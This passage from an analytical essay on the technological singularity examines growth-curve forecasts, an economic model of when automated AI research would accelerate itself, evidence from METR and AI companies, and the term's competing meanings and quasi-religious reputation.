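The American astrophysicist Eric Chaisson avoids lists of great events by measuring energy rate density, the power that flows through each kilogram of a system. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram and a resting human body about 1.4, more than 7,000 times as much. Chaisson uses this quantity to compare galaxies, living things, societies and machines on a single scale. Researchers still have to choose which systems to compare, but others can repeat their measurements. Energy rate density may not measure complexity, however, because a 60-watt incandescent bulb that weighs 30 grams uses 2,000 watts per kilogram and is much simpler than a person.

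*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) reports that Chaisson accepts that change accelerates and that superintelligence may be the next evolutionary leap. But he sees no reason to think this leap would be "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems". The milestone plots support him, because on a straight line where each gap between milestones is about half the last, the next step has the same proportions as every earlier one. To be special, that step would need something besides the acceleration, such as machines that improve themselves. Chaisson's argument is less reassuring for humans, because a step that is ordinary in the history of the universe could still end the human species.

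### More points than Adams had

Henry Adams also divided the past into ever shorter periods and worked out when they would end. The dates in his calculation and the later ones fall fairly close to the latest event that each author included:

| Calculation | Published | Latest event | Series ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1909 | End of mechanical thought, 1900 | 1921 |
| Modis, the fit he rejected | 2002 | Internet, 1995 | Before 2026 |
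| Panov | 2005 | End of the Communist bloc, 1991 | 2004 |
| Korotayev, from Modis's data | 2018 | Internet, 1995 | 2029 |

The later calculations are mathematically better because they use a constant ratio instead of Adams's square roots. But Adams chose where his phases began and ended, and later authors made more choices of this kind. As evidence that the whole of history is accelerating towards a date in this century, their plots mostly repeat his argument with more points.

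By the first section's rule, Kurzweil's plot adds little, since he denied that anyone could extend it. Modis added an S-curve with dates for future milestones, so he took more risk of being wrong. Korotayev's equation adds a definite rate for every year, though he gave up its most striking prediction by interpreting 2029 as a turning point. Chaisson added a measurement that doesn't depend on ranking historical events by importance.

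## Whether AI research now speeds itself up

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Economists who study research have since worked out under what conditions this would happen. Whether those conditions hold depends on quantities that AI companies could measure.

### The research equation

Let A be the level of a technology, such as how efficiently AI algorithms use computing power, and let S be research effort, the amount of research work going on at a given time. Then

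dA/dt = d S^a A^f

where d is a constant. The exponent a is the return to effort. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1 they partly duplicate or wait for one another. The exponent f describes what past discoveries do to new ones. They help if f is positive, hinder if it is negative and make no difference if it is zero. Michael Kremer used the same equation with population in place of research effort.

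While people do the research, S depends on how many of them firms hire. If AI systems do it, a better technology also means more or better researchers. In the simplest case S rises in step with A, and the equation becomes, apart from a constant,

dA/dt = d A^(a+f)

Growth outruns an exponential if a + f is greater than 1. For f below 1, that is the same as requiring

r = a/(1 − f) > 1

Here r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. When the technology doubles, so does the artificial workforce, and the extra effort produces r further doublings. The table takes a = 1 and d = 0.1 a year, and starts the technology at 1:

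| f | r | Growth | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | Linear | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | Exponential | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Hyperbolic | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

AI does all the research in each of the three cases, so full automation is not enough for an explosion. With f = −1, every doubling of the technology makes further progress twice as hard, which cancels the effect of doubling the workforce.

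The value of r also depends on how A is measured. Squaring a technology's usual index, for example, gives twice as many doublings and an r twice as large. The threshold of 1 therefore applies only if research effort rises in proportion to A as measured. If effort rises as A^b instead, the condition is that r × b exceeds 1, and the choice of measure no longer affects the answer.

### What harder ideas imply

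Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treated growth as the number of effective researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across various industries, products and firms, they found that research effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. David Thorstad used their figure of an eighteenfold rise in the effort behind Moore's law to argue against Nick Bostrom. In terms of the equation, they found that f is below 1.

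But f can be below 1 even when r is well above 1. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or 21 or 22 times in all. The eighteenfold rise in research effort amounts to a little over four doublings, so r was about 5. With r at 5, a loop from chips back to chip design would have sped up if each 1% gain in transistors had added more than 0.2% to research effort.

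Software may be a better candidate for such a loop than chips, because a company can copy an improved program at once, without building a factory. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the returns to software research and argued that they could be high enough for AI progress to accelerate once AI systems took over the research.

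*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds two factors that r leaves out: how much progress jumps when AI first takes over the research, and how far software is from its limits. Even if r is well above 1, an explosion is small when there is little left to improve. For example, if algorithms could become only a hundred times more efficient, the process would end before the seventh doubling. The two papers are not independent evidence about r, since both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates.

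A large artificial workforce might also be unable to do all its research in parallel. The economist Phil Trammell discusses this problem in a July 2026 Epoch AI report, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In the research equation, such limits lower a. If a were 0.5, doubling the workforce would speed up research by only 41%, and with f = 0 the value of r would fall from 1 to 0.5.

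### The tasks left to people

AI systems might also do most but not all research tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper that became a book chapter, Aghion, Jones and Jones started from an observation by the economist William Baumol. He observed that industries whose productivity rises very quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth may then depend more on what is essential and hard to improve than on what people do well.

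Aghion and his co-authors modelled this with a "weak link" economy, in which more of one task cannot easily make up for less of another. In their example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Almost everything is eventually automated, yet output grows at a steady exponential rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them have become so valuable. This is one possible explanation for why two centuries of automation have not made economic growth explode.

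The same can happen in research. Suppose that AI does some share of research tasks at unlimited speed, and that all the human researchers move to the rest. Weak links then limit how many times faster the research can go. The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is zero when research needs every task in fixed proportions:

| Share of tasks that AI does | Limit, elasticity 0 | Limit, elasticity 0.5 |
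|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times faster | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

If people kept a fixed 1% of the tasks, there would therefore be no finite-time singularity, but research could still become 10,000 times faster. The limit also rises whenever AI takes over another task. At an elasticity of 0.5, if the human share shrinks by 5% a year, the limit grows exponentially, at about 11% a year. For growth to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over the remaining tasks at a rising rate, or take over all of them.

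In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, whose research equation Kremer borrowed, argues that automating intelligence could quite possibly make the economy grow faster, but that weak links will likely slow the acceleration. As evidence, he points out that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive.

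### Why scarce computing power could stop the loop

AI systems doing research could propose thousands of changes to a training method in an hour, but they would have to train models to find out which changes worked. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computing on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Without more chips, a larger number of AI systems would still have to wait for the results of their experiments.

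How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. Suppose thinking likewise accounts for a constant third of research effort, and the supply of chips is fixed. Effort then rises only as the cube root of the workforce, so doubling effort takes eight times as many AI researchers, and r would have to exceed 3 instead of 1.

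If thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, the loop is weaker still. As AI researchers become abundant, each addition makes less difference, and research effort approaches a ceiling set by the available chips. In that case, if f is below 1, growth slows whatever the initial value of r. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's authors, had earlier tried to estimate how well researchers and experimental computing can substitute for each other, but their results were inconclusive.

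Better algorithms would help, because they allow more experiments on the same chips. But some algorithms are an improvement only in very large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that progress in algorithms for the initial training of language models cut the computing required by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale, and by only 1.5 at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

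C = min(A, T) × T

C is what the model can do, A is the efficiency of its algorithms, and T is the computing power used to train it. If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, C doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to a million, C stays at 10,000 until somebody builds more computers.

The world's stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and more capable models bring in money to buy more chips. This adds another feedback loop, but it is slower than one that involves only software because it requires factories and power stations and can be delayed by planning disputes. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

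### How near the loop is to its threshold

Forecasters want to know whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes the question as part of forecasting AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly over the past five years. Two METR researchers worked on the September paper with seven other economists.

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues when the number of human researchers, the supply of computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

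1. The return to research, which is r. AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and the number of researchers and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled, so r is about 1.
2. The response of AI capabilities to better algorithms. The authors use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. They define capability as the exponential of the index and estimate the response at 6.5, so that a threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points.
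3. The response of research effort to AI capabilities. The authors have almost no direct evidence for this.

They therefore calculated how large the unknown response would have to be. With the other two numbers at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to become about 15% more productive when its staff switched from one to the other.

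Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

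That conclusion depends heavily on the estimate for algorithms. The paper lists several others, and they lead to very different thresholds if research effort tripled each year in every case. The exact threshold of 1/6.5 a point is a continuously compounded rate, so over 16 points it comes to e^(16/6.5), where e is the base of natural logarithms. That is nearly a twelvefold gain:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Productivity gain needed over 16 points |
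|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | about 790 times |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 19 times |
| Initial training, the authors' choice | 3 times | 12 times |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 9 times |
| All stages, a 2026 estimate | 10 times | 3.2 times |

A real fourfold gain would be enough under the highest estimate, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which is too low in every row. People also misjudge such gains. In METR's randomised trial of 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Even a correct figure for individual tasks would overstate the gain for research as a whole, because human work is only one of its inputs.

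The return may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the recent return would be almost exactly at the threshold. The evidence leans toward AI research being below the threshold, but it's hard to say how far below, or whether it is below at all.

Crossing the threshold might bring only a temporary speedup. If training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process a thousand times more efficient would not quite double the efficiency of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can easily check its own work, as in coding and parts of mathematics. Research might then speed up with little effect on the rest of the economy.

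### What has sped up so far

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20%, and by other estimates the recent doubling time is about four months.

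A self-improving technology would produce shrinking doubling times, but so would a single change to a faster exponential. The newest models have also reached the limit of what the test can measure. In spring 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The measure could also overstate a model's ability. Like the machine in Toby Ord's example that stops failing, a model that became fully reliable would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely capable.

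Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change came ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent, so AI agents that do research can hardly have caused it. Since then, the best score has risen by a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. On the scale Cunningham and colleagues use, a steady rise in points is exponential growth, with no further acceleration.

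AI companies have published more direct evidence about research, nearly all of it self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff moved from writing all their code, to borrowing snippets from chatbots, to using agents that edit whole files. A newsletter article, *RSI Is the New AGI*, reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code. Each engineer now adds about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But lines of code measure research only loosely, as do counts of scientific papers, which Derek de Solla Price found were growing much faster than important discoveries.

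Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This ability is closer to what a self-improvement loop would require, because deciding what to try is one of the tasks that might otherwise stay with people.

OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much AI its researchers use. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the last steep rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Such spending suggests that researchers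 find AI useful, but it measures an input to research rather than the results. If research effort has grown much faster than before while capabilities have improved at their old pace, the return to effort has fallen. It may be too early to tell, since research done in the summer would not yet affect many published results.

METR has tried to measure what AI agents discover by themselves. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated very roughly that each further 1% gain had taken 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, then started from a record set in March 2026 and made only small contributions. The same $10,000 would have paid for people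 to achieve a gain of about 4%.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think AI agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, their early successes are a poor guide to what they could do once the easy improvements are gone. The speedrun fits this view, because people had already made most of the easy gains by March 2026.

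*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that research speeds itself up only if the improvements made in one cycle also increase the capacity to make the next ones, so using more AI in research is not enough by itself. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. That would be full automation, but whether each successor arrived sooner than the last would still depend on r and on the supply of chips.

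### What the threshold adds to Good and Solomonoff

Good had no equation, and Ray Solomonoff's equations assumed the outcome. He assumed that a research community of fixed size makes steady percentage progress, which amounts to setting f at 1. Any feedback from machines to research then leads to infinity. If f can be lower, the same feedback may produce linear growth, exponential growth or an explosion, depending on numbers that researchers can estimate.

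The measurable threshold is new content by the first section's rule. Acceleration cannot sustain itself where the product of the three numbers stays below 1, a case Good's inference did not allow for. Jones had published the equation by 1995, but economists had used it for research done by people.

The threshold is hard to test. The least certain number is how much a better model adds to research, and outsiders have almost no data on what share of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI. Experiments inside the companies could measure both. Until then, critics can check the arithmetic of Cunningham and colleagues but not the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

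## One idea or several, and what the word has been used for

Cunningham and colleagues could work out a threshold for self-sustaining AI research without assuming that growth becomes infinite or the future unknowable. The word "singularity" covers all three ideas, and several authors have tried to separate them or to justify keeping them together.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the claims in "Three Major Singularity Schools", an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) published on its blog. For each school he distinguished a modest core claim from a strong one:

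| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be different in kind | Nobody can predict anything after that point |
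| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows before physical limits stop the process |

He named Kurzweil as an advocate of the first, Vinge of the second, and Good and himself of the third. He thought the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to contradict each other.

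His example is someone who extends Moore's law past the first smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. According to the strong event horizon claim, this must fail because it requires outguessing a superhuman mind. According to the strong explosion claim, progress will have outpaced Moore's law long before 2099, because the researchers will think at the speed of transistors. The two claims also conflict, since anyone who says machines will improve themselves up to physical limits is predicting what superhuman minds will do.

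The core claims support each other only loosely, and none implies another. If technology speeds up its own development, smarter-than-human machines may arrive sooner, and their arrival would give technology another way to speed up its development.

Yudkowsky also required a thesis to have premises and a conclusion, so he rejected an old Extropian FAQ's definition of the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down. Every S-curve has such a point, and nothing about human affairs follows from it. His own scheme leaves out infinite growth. He disliked seeing the three schools "mashed up into Singularity paste".

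### Sandberg's nine meanings

Sandberg agreed that these three were the main groupings, but he listed nine meanings. He labelled 18 models, or groups of models, with the meanings each one fits, and most have more than one label.

| Meaning | What happens | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | 14 |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over | 7 |
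| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of technology | 6 |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinite at a date | 5 |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection leads to a crisis | 3 |
| Inflexion point | Growth passes its fastest point and starts to slow | 3 |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Minds greater than human appear | 1 |
| Prediction horizon | People can no longer predict the future | 1 |
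| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter in a strong feedback loop | 0 |

By 2009, researchers had modelled the oldest claim many times but had hardly modelled the intelligence explosion. Sandberg called this gap perhaps the most important and hardest problem in the field. He didn't count Ray Solomonoff's equations as a model of an intelligence explosion, presumably because they describe a growing number of researchers who don't get any cleverer.

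Some of the meanings are nearly opposite. Someone who expects an inflexion point thinks change is about to slow down, so Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil could both have announced a singularity in the 2040s while making contrary forecasts.

Other uses of the word have little to do with AI. In one complexity-disaster model, a city's output rises more than proportionally with its size, and growth would become infinite at a finite date if resources never ran out. Because they do run out, the city needs one innovation after another to avoid collapse. The time available for each is proportional to 1/X^(β−1), where X is the city's size and β is an exponent above 1. If β is 1.25, a city that has grown sixteenfold has half as long as before to find its next innovation.

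The one model of a prediction horizon has no superhuman minds in it either. It describes a market in which prices and quantities respond to each other step by step. For some patterns of supply and demand, small forecast errors grow exponentially. An error of 0.1% that doubles at every step exceeds 100% after ten steps.

### Eden's formula

Eden tried to put the idea back together with a formula:

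singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence

He claimed that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century have these three features. By discontinuity he meant a turning point in human history, which might last hours or decades. The formula fits Vinge's 1993 essay well, but the other well-known authors fit it less neatly:

| Author | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Superintelligence |
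|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam, 1958 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good, 1965 | Only once the explosion starts | Yes | Yes |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Yes | In human life, but not in the curve | Yes |

I. J. Good's account fits if the acceleration may begin with the first ultraintelligent machine, and Kurzweil's fits if a smooth curve can produce a turning point. Ulam's doesn't fit, although Eden traces the modern term to Ulam's sentence and calls that sentence the canonical definition.

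An earlier definition by Eden and his colleagues included only acceleration and discontinuity, because they took superintelligence to be implied. Ulam's account fits that definition, but so does Henry Adams's, which included both elements in 1909. Superintelligence is therefore the only part of the formula that separates the singularity from earlier accounts of accelerating change.

The three parts also overlap. Eden explains the discontinuity by the arrival of superintelligence, which he compares to an event horizon, so one part of the formula is a supposed effect of another. The formula also leaves open who becomes superintelligent. Eden distinguishes a singularity of machines, which writers usually describe as a threat, from a singularity of enhanced humans, which they usually describe as a triumph over disease and ageing. He blames much of the public confusion on mixing up the two.

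### What the combination could explain

Someone who wants to keep a single concept can argue that each claim fills a gap in another. Good's inference gives no date for the first ultraintelligent machine, but a curve of computer prices can suggest one. Good's loop then explains why anything unusual should happen when the curve reaches a certain point, which the curve itself doesn't explain. Together they predict that progress will leave its old curve soon after computing becomes cheap enough for machines to do research, and neither predicts this alone.

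The number of potential inventors, the cause of acceleration in Michael Kremer's model, might explain both past and future growth. It would explain why growth sped up for millennia and why it stopped speeding up in the twentieth century, when people began to have fewer children. The acceleration might resume if programs could do the work of inventors. Sandberg concludes that extremely rapid growth is likely if minds become cheap to copy.

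But the explanation needs only two of the claims, acceleration and machines that do research, and the machines need not be superintelligent. Sandberg summarises a 1998 model by Robin Hanson in which machines become cheap enough to replace human workers. The economy then grows at least ten times as fast as now and doubles within months, even though Hanson didn't assume that a larger economy would speed up technology. The event horizon claim adds nothing to this explanation, and its strong form would rule out Hanson's forecast.

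### Borrowed evidence

Combining the claims also makes it easy to use evidence for one as if it supported another. A chart of falling computer prices is evidence of acceleration, but it may also make a reader more confident that superintelligence is near and that nobody can foresee its effects. Sandberg thinks historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky also insists that an intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general acceleration of the economy or technology.

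Suppose someone thinks technology has an 80% chance of continuing to accelerate. If it does, she gives an intelligence explosion a 50% chance, and if both happen, she gives a 50% chance that the future becomes unpredictable. The chance of all three is then 20%. Conclusive proof of acceleration would raise it only to 25%, but someone who thinks of the three as one idea might take the same proof as establishing all of them.

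Critics make the same mistake in reverse. Sandberg complains that the term has led people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and can therefore be ignored as physically impossible. An argument against infinite growth doesn't refute Good's inference, which doesn't involve infinity.

Evidence for one of these ideas can sometimes support another. Machines that do research need a lot of computing power, so cheaper computing makes it more likely that they will arrive soon, though it doesn't make them better at improving themselves once they exist.

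### From the Extropians to Altman

The Extropians, whose email list hosted the debate with Vinge in 1998, took up the idea early. Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean someone who works to make one happen. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky presented the singularity as a secular event that would benefit the world and that people could help bring about. The same year he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which at first aimed to hasten it. Within eight months he began to doubt that high intelligence would automatically bring benevolence, and he turned to the problem of making AI safe.

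Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis then took the word into business education. Their Singularity University, which taught executives about fast-moving technologies, opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in California. In 2012 Yudkowsky's institute, which worked on superintelligence, sold its name and its annual Singularity Summit to the university. The next year the institute dropped the word "singularity" and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

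Nick Bostrom also encountered these ideas in the 1990s, as a transhumanist. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes the transhumanists as a quasi-utopian movement that expected accelerating technology to bring about a singularity. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) dropped the word but kept the idea of an intelligence explosion. He complained that people had used "singularity" in too many senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura". He also argued that the case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously didn't depend on fitting curves to past growth. Goertzel (2015) found Bostrom's arguments very close to Yudkowsky's earlier ones.

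Researchers have found the narrower term, "intelligence explosion", easier to refine. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion driven by better software alone, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs both of these and AI improvements to chip production.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, returned to the older word in June 2025 in an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*. The essay combines all three of Yudkowsky's schools. It opens with the claim that "we are past the event horizon", describes progress as one smooth exponential curve, and treats the use of AI in AI research as an early form of self-improvement. Altman also suggested that robots might do useful work in the physical world by 2027, and that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. These forecasts may prove right, but they abandon the most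 distinctive part of Vinge's view in its strong form, that nobody can predict what happens beyond the event horizon.

Researchers in 2026 have used different terms when studying how AI might speed up its own development. Phil Trammell's Epoch AI report on the limits of parallel research has "technological singularity" in its title, while Cunningham and colleagues write about recursive self-improvement and Toby Ord about intelligence explosions. The choice of term makes little difference to their arguments.

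### A religious idea?

Bostrom's word "millenarian" refers to an old complaint, which some of the movement's own members shared. In 1998 the Extropian philosopher Max More wrote that the singularity combined technological excitement with the essence of Christian apocalyptic hopes. People who mocked the idea called it "the rapture of the nerds". The journalist John Horgan introduced his Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, by comparing Yudkowsky's beliefs with the geneticist Francis Collins's belief in the resurrection of Jesus. The comparison shows Horgan's astonishment but isn't an argument against Yudkowsky's beliefs.

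The case for a religious ancestry centres on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. Teilhard thought that evolution was heading towards ever greater complexity and consciousness, and that minds would finally unite at what he called the Omega Point. According to Fisher and Severini, the American essayist Megan O'Gieblyn showed in 2021 that his ideas strongly resemble those of the Singularitarians and may have influenced them directly. The physicist Frank Tipler borrowed the name "Omega Point" for a theory in which a collapsing universe reaches a state of infinite information. Sandberg remarks that hardly anyone believes in infinite progress, and cites Tipler's theory as the one possible exception. Astronomers have since found that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which makes the collapse unlikely.

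An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe began in a very dense state, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists suspected him of bringing the religious idea of creation into cosmology. The discovery of the cosmic background radiation in the 1960s persuaded most of them that he was right. Chalmers likewise thought the singularity deserved serious philosophical attention despite its reputation.

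The comparison has more force against some of Kurzweil's statements. He called the singularity humanity's destiny, and he called the growth of order the ultimate story of the world. When a documentary film-maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." No measurement could show that the universe has a purpose. But neither the price of computing nor Good's argument depends on such statements.

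Two chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection that Eden co-edited, examine the grounds for belief. In "Software Immortals", Diane Proudfoot asks whether the hope of living forever as a computer program is science or faith. That hope is separate from the claims about growth and self-improvement, since someone could expect an intelligence explosion without expecting to live forever. In "Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic", Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that believers have neither a sound theoretical argument nor adequate evidence, so they rely on faith. The three don't conclude that the singularity won't happen.

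Only evidence could answer Bringsjord and his co-authors; pointing out that ancestry is irrelevant doesn't. There was little evidence when they wrote, three years after Sandberg had found no model of an intelligence explosion. Researchers have since estimated the returns to AI research and how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. The estimates are uncertain enough that someone can reasonably think an explosion possible without relying on faith, but being certain that it will happen still goes well beyond the evidence.

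The repeated postponement of the singularity also looks millenarian, but Bostrom explains it in more ordinary terms. Futurists often expect human-level AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to attract attention, far enough away for unknown breakthroughs to happen first, and close to the time a typical forecaster has left before retirement.

### Assumptions about history

Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at a range of tasks, depends more on assumptions about history than on technical facts. They divide the two sides into transformationalists and skeptics. Transformationalists expect AGI to arrive soon and change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists consider this inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics also make long-term forecasts, but with different models,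 while strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making.

The two sides answer three questions differently:

1. Can anything that isn't biological be intelligent, and could people tell if it were?
2. How far back and how far ahead should forecasters look? The economist Daron Acemoglu limits his estimates of AI's effects to ten years, while Kurzweil starts from the Big Bang.
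3. Will innovations come faster than the bottlenecks that hold up further progress?

Fisher and Severini think that science can't prove an answer to any of these questions. A forecast by Modis shows how much an assumption can matter. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. The figure for the United States is now about 92%. Modis was right that growth had to slow, since no more than 100% of people can use the internet, but he couldn't tell from this where it would stop.

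They also suspect that Bostrom reintroduced Singularitarian assumptions when he replaced growth curves with surveys of experts. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, and only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied. The criticism is fair, but later surveys used a much broader sample. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. But a broader sample doesn't show where the respondents got their expectations, and some may well have read Kurzweil.

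The thesis is weakest on the question about bottlenecks. Fisher and Severini argue against the transformationalists by citing Bloom, Jones and colleagues, who found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. But an explosion is possible even with falling productivity if the returns to research, r, are high enough, and researchers can estimate r. Technical facts therefore matter more in this part of the dispute than Fisher and Severini allow.

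They also add a "competition explosion" to the intelligence explosion and speed explosion that Chalmers had distinguished, and they credit the idea to Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge argued that superhuman machines would give their owners such an advantage that people would do anything to build them first.

Competition differs from Chalmers's two mechanisms, in which each improvement in machines helps to produce the next. It attracts money and people to research, but budgets limit how much of either, and rivals who keep secrets repeat each other's work. That duplication lowers *a*, the return to effort in the research equation. But competition does help to answer the objection Chalmers took most seriously, that people might choose not to continue.

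Competition could produce runaway feedback only through people's beliefs. The more firmly companies and governments expect AGI, the harder they race to build it, and the resulting progress strengthens their expectation. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.
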